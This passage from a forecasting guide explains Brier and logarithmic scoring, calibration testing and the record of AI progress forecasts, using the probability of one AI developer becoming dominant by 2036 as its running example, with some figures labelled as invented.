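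Readers also differ over whether a given number is large. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of an AI catastrophe at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor consider that figure about a thousand times too high for the label. Comparing the number with a more familiar chance can help. For example, 16% is about the chance of rolling a six with a die, and few people would ignore a one-in-six chance of losing their home.

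Policymakers often need a second figure. Sarma and colleagues point out that an official can learn little from a 20% chance of some event about whether a particular policy would change it. An estimate of 16% under current policy and 11% if companies had to share their best systems (the 11% is invented) would be more useful. Publishing a forecast can also change what happens, since a widely believed prediction that one company will dominate could attract investors to it or lead a government to break it up. The 16% allows for such reactions, so the chance if governments do nothing needs a separate figure.

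## Check calibration before the question is settled

Nobody can score the 16% until 2037, and even then one outcome will prove little. If no developer is dominant by the deadline, forecasters who said 2%, 16% and 30% will all have considered that result more likely than not. But the same forecasters can answer questions that resolve within months, and anyone can score those answers. A forecaster can also find some mistakes in the 16% without waiting for the outcome.

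### Two scoring rules

The *Brier score* is the squared difference between a forecast and the result, where an event that happens counts as 1 and one that doesn't counts as 0. A 16% forecast scores (0.16 − 0)², or 0.026, if the event doesn't happen, and (0.16 − 1)², or 0.706, if it does. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25.

The *logarithmic score* is −ln(q), where q is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened and ln is the natural logarithm. The 16% forecast scores −ln(0.84), or 0.17, if the event doesn't happen, and −ln(0.16), or 1.83, if it does.

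Both rules reward honest figures. If a forecaster's real credence is p and the stated figure is f, the expected Brier score is

p × (1 − f)² + (1 − p) × f² = p × (1 − p) + (f − p)².

Only the last term depends on f, and it is smallest when f equals p. Someone with a credence of 16% expects a score of 0.134 from saying 16%, 0.154 from saying 30% and 0.160 from saying zero. The expected logarithmic score is also lowest at f = p. A rule that used the absolute gap between forecast and outcome instead of its square would reward dishonesty, because the same person would expect 0.27 from saying 16% but only 0.16 from saying zero.

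The Brier and logarithmic scoring rules differ most on rare events. If something happens after one forecaster gave it 1% and another gave it 0.1%, their Brier scores are almost the same, at 0.98 and 0.998, but their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 6.9. A forecaster who said zero gets an infinite logarithmic penalty, so the Brier score is safer when people round small probabilities down to zero.

A well-calibrated forecaster can still get a poor Brier score, where lower is better. Suppose 16 of 100 events happen. One forecaster says 16% every time. Another says 60% for 20 of the events, of which 12 happen, and 5% for the other 80, of which four happen. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first scores 0.134 and the second 0.086, because the second can tell likely events from unlikely ones.

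### How many questions a test needs

Suppose a forecaster says 5% on many questions, and we want to know whether such events happen 5% of the time or 10%. With 20 questions, we would expect one event in the first case and two in the second, and luck could easily hide the difference. By a standard calculation, we would need about 185 comparable questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true rate of 10%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. We would then expect about nine events if the rate is 5% and about 18 if it is 10%.

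| Stated probability | True frequency | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 16% | 32% | about 50 |
| 5% | 10% | about 185 |
| 1% | 2% | about 980 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | about 9,900 |

The calculation assumes that the questions are independent, but questions about AI rarely are, because one surprising year can affect all of them. If each pair of outcomes has a correlation of 0.1, the earlier formula for people who share sources makes 185 questions worth fewer than ten independent ones. No number of questions with that correlation would be worth more than ten, so a forecaster should choose questions that depend on different things.

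Large calibration errors are much easier to find than small ones. If someone's 90% ranges contain the right answer only half the time, 20 independent questions are almost always enough to detect the overconfidence.

### The record on AI

The 2022 tournament on existential risk drew 169 domain experts and superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 of its 172 questions to resolve. Both groups had given low probabilities to what AI went on to achieve:

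| Result | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a mathematics test | 21% | 9% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 44% | 20% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 9% | 2% |

The experts gave these four results between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. All four have much the same cause, that AI improved faster than expected, so a combined ratio of about 3 seems more sensible than the product of the four ratios. That product is about 65, which would be very strong evidence for trusting the experts on AI. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

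They weren't pessimistic about technology in general. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend.

A more recent panel made a similar mistake. In November and December 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its experts about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming problems. The median forecast for the best score was 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The test had only 15 problems, though, so 33% meant solving five. One reader pointed out that earlier models had solved three between them, which makes the jump look smaller.

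Another group did better. Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people, mostly recruited online, predicted the state of AI at the end of 2025. Half of them expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030.

| Measure | When people forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, AI research problems (expert baseline = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 72% | 88% | 81% |
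| Cybench, cybersecurity | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, everyday computer use | 25% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath, hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 41% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The medians for benchmarks were mostly close, but the revenue forecast was only about half the true figure, partly because the survey's starting figure was several months out of date. The group also gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its official risk rating for cybersecurity, 30% for biological and similar weapons, and 65% for models acting on their own. OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than saying 50% each time, but three questions are far too few to judge anyone's calibration.

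By 2026 most forecasts were again too low. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, more than most people expected, and AI reached 94% by September. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve an open mathematical problem as important as the Millennium Prize problems. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and AI proved another, the Riemann hypothesis, in November.

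Todd gives two reasons for the low forecasts. In early 2025 nobody knew whether a recent acceleration would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also hadn't fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% on a test can represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. But Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP and employment by now.

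A different selection of forecasts gives the opposite impression. Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions* found that notable public predictions about 2025 mostly overestimated AI. For example, Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. None did, which gives the forecast a Brier score of 0.36. Todd's more cautious forecast, a 7% chance of AI solving one by December 2027, scored worse, at 0.86. Taylor points out that people who make notable predictions about the near future tend to be those who expect impressive AI. Surveys that ask everyone the same questions largely avoid this selection bias, so they are better evidence of whether forecasters as a group underestimate AI.

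### What faster progress means for dominance

Most people underestimated AI on these questions, but nearly all the questions were about how good the best AI would be. Dominance depends on the gap between the best developer and the rest, so the underestimates alone don't justify raising the 16%. Suppose someone had predicted scores of 150 and 147 for the top two companies on Epoch's index, and they reached 170 and 167. The forecast would have been 20 points too low for each company but correct about the 3-point gap between them.

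Faster progress makes automated AI research likely to come sooner, but automating research is only one step on the main route to dominance. The track record doesn't show whether anyone can keep a lead.

Success on short-term questions does not show whose long-term views to trust. In the 2022 tournament, the correlations between accuracy on the resolved questions and beliefs about long-term risks were all close to zero. Sarma and colleagues also warn that someone who is well calibrated on precise short-term questions can still be badly calibrated on vague long-term ones.

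The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review that publishes and grades its own predictions, hints at where forecasts about developers go wrong. It was right on 57% of 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, counting partial successes as half. Among those made up to 2024, it scored 75% on industry but only 38% each on geopolitics and investment. The last two categories had just four predictions each, so one more success would have raised either score to 63%. The report lists choosing "the right trend and the wrong protagonist" as one of its recurring errors. Someone could similarly be right that AI will take over AI research but wrong about which company benefits. These predictions can't test calibration because they had no probabilities attached, so there is no stated confidence to compare with the 57% success rate.

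### Forecasts ten years ahead

*Four Ways to Scale Up* (2021) repeats the common claim that Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who has studied forecasters since the 1980s, found that accuracy disappears once a forecast looks more than three to five years ahead. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) correct this claim in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*. The original project found that accuracy fell with time, but it had no data on accuracy beyond five years.

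The new paper reports forecasts from 1988 and 1997, in which a total of 47 participants estimated how likely various countries were to become declared nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists in nuclear weapons were more accurate, with an average Brier score of 0.034, compared with 0.057 for the others. They also beat a rule that always gave the true average rate for each period, which nobody could have known in advance. The 1997 group also forecast changes to national borders. Specialists scored 0.097 on these and the others 0.092, which is no real difference, and errors grew with time 2.5 times as fast as in the nuclear forecasts.

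Useful forecasts over ten years or more are therefore possible, at least for some subjects. But Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose subjects that change slowly, and AI changes very fast. The study was also small, with 15 nuclear specialists. Its answer scale moved in steps of ten percentage points, so 65% of the answers were zero.

Forecasts of technology have a weaker record. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (2018) cites a review that found a success rate of 38% to 39% for forecasts up to ten years ahead and 14% for longer ones. A forecast counted as a success if the event came within 30% of the predicted time, or within three years of the predicted date for a ten-year forecast. AI may be even harder to forecast. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 predictions about AI timelines in which experts' forecasts looked no different from those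 of non-experts, or from past predictions that had already failed.

Many old forecasts are worded too vaguely to score. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* finds that this problem is often worse for long-range forecasts. The running question has a precise deadline, but its answer could still be disputed.

### Checks that need no outcome

Some overconfidence is visible before the answers are known. Carlini (2025) asked readers of his website 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030, and for each one they gave a range they were 90% sure contained the answer. On a question about programming contests, the ranges were so narrow and scattered that no possible result would fall inside more than half of them. Even well-calibrated people could all miss one question together, but Carlini found overconfidence on every question. Wider ranges would have avoided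 it. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* found that AI experts surveyed in 2016 had done much better, with only one of their 90% ranges having failed so far, though a later survey made the author doubt how much they really knew.

A forecaster can look for similar problems in the running question.

**Do the possibilities add up to 100%?** Suppose a forecaster considers each of the nine futures from the earlier partition separately. The figures below are invented.

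| Future | First guess | Corrected | Chance of a dominant developer | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | 10% | 8% | 0% | 0.0% |
| Halt | 15% | 12% | 0% | 0.0% |
| State-run project | 15% | 12% | 25% | 3.0% |
| Merger | 5% | 4% | 25% | 1.0% |
| Newcomer with a new method | 5% | 4% | 25% | 1.0% |
| Newcomer with today's method | 10% | 8% | 10% | 0.8% |
| Breakaway | 20% | 16% | 25% | 4.0% |
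| Continuation | 35% | 28% | 5% | 1.4% |
| Catch-all | 10% | 8% | 10% | 0.8% |
| **Total** | **125%** | **100%** | | **12.0%** |

The first guesses add up to 125% instead of 100%. Dividing each by 1.25 lowers the chance of a dominant developer from 15% to 12%, so the original figure was close to the 16% estimate mostly because of this mistake. Dividing is the simplest fix, but it would be better to work out which futures were given too high a probability.

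**Does a later deadline get a higher figure?** A dominant developer by 2046 can't be less likely than one by 2036. If the yearly risk stayed constant at f, the chance over T years would be 1 − (1 − f)^T. A 16% chance over the ten years to 2036 would then mean about 1.7% a year, which gives 7% by the end of 2030 and 29% by the end of 2046. The risk doesn't have to be constant, but a forecaster should be able to defend the pattern. Someone who gives 15% for 2030 and 16% for 2036 implies that if nobody is dominant by the end of 2030, there is only about a 1% chance that anyone will be in the next six years. That makes sense only if the race will almost certainly be over by the end of 2030.

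**Does rewording change the answer?** A few weeks later, the forecaster could estimate the chance that rivals and governments together will remain able, every day until the end of 2036, to stop any single developer from getting its way. This is the exact opposite of the running question, so the answer should be 84%. If it is 95%, the forecaster's credence in dominance is between 5% and 16%, and the original wording may have made the danger seem more vivid.

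AI systems make this check easier, because they can answer 20 versions of a question without remembering the earlier ones. They now forecast well enough for this to be worthwhile. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that an AI system came third in a recent Metaculus Cup, a contest of about 50 questions for both people and machines.

**Do separate methods agree?** The precedents gave a starting figure of about 5%. Raising it to 16% requires evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of about 3.6, and the news of late 2026 supplied only about 1.2. Either the remaining factor of 3 comes from earlier evidence that AI differs from those precedents, or one of the two estimates, 5% or 16%, is wrong. Agreement between methods is weak evidence when they share inputs.

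Passing all these checks doesn't make an estimate accurate, since a forecaster can be perfectly consistent and still be wrong about how AI develops.

### Near-term test questions

To test a view about dominance, the questions should be ones on which people with different views expect different results. The main disagreement is over whether leads in AI will tend to grow or shrink. One forecaster on each side might answer as follows, with invented probabilities:

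| Question, to be settled on 31 December 2027 | Leads grow | Leads shrink |
|---|---|---|
| Is the top company on Epoch's index more than seven points (about six months) ahead of the second? | 25% | 5% |
| Have at least three companies held the top score during 2027? | 20% | 50% |
| Has an open-weight model matched the best score that any model had on 30 June? | 40% | 70% |
| Is OpenAI's or Anthropic's annualised revenue more than three times the other's? | 15% | 5% |
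| Has a developer or government confirmed the theft of a leading closed model? | 10% | 20% |

The last question resembles a prediction in the State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) that an AI-led cyberattack will steal a complete closed model. Theft matters here because a leader that can't protect its systems will struggle to stay ahead.

Suppose the answers turn out to be no, yes, yes, no and no. The first forecaster's average Brier score is 0.22 and the second's is 0.08. Their logarithmic scores total 3.08 and 1.38. Before rounding, these totals differ by 1.71, roughly the natural logarithm of 5.5, so the results were about 5.5 times as likely under the second forecaster's probabilities as under the first's.

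Bayes' rule can turn that ratio into a new estimate. If the first view implies a 28% chance of a dominant developer and the second a 4% chance, someone who trusts them equally starts at 16%. These results raise the second view's weight to about 85%, which lowers the estimate to 8%. That change is too large because the questions overlap. For example, if three companies have taken turns in the lead, a long lead is already less likely. Reducing the ratio from 5.5 to 3 to allow for the overlap gives an estimate of 10%.

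The test may also fail to check the forecasts of many people who expect leads to grow, because they think the growth will start only when AI does most AI research. If that hasn't happened by the end of 2027, they could agree with every figure in the last column and still expect a dominant developer by 2036. They need a conditional question, such as whether the leader's advantage will grow in the year after AI takes over most of the leader's research. Nobody can score their answer until the condition is met, but they can write it down now, before they know which companies are ahead.
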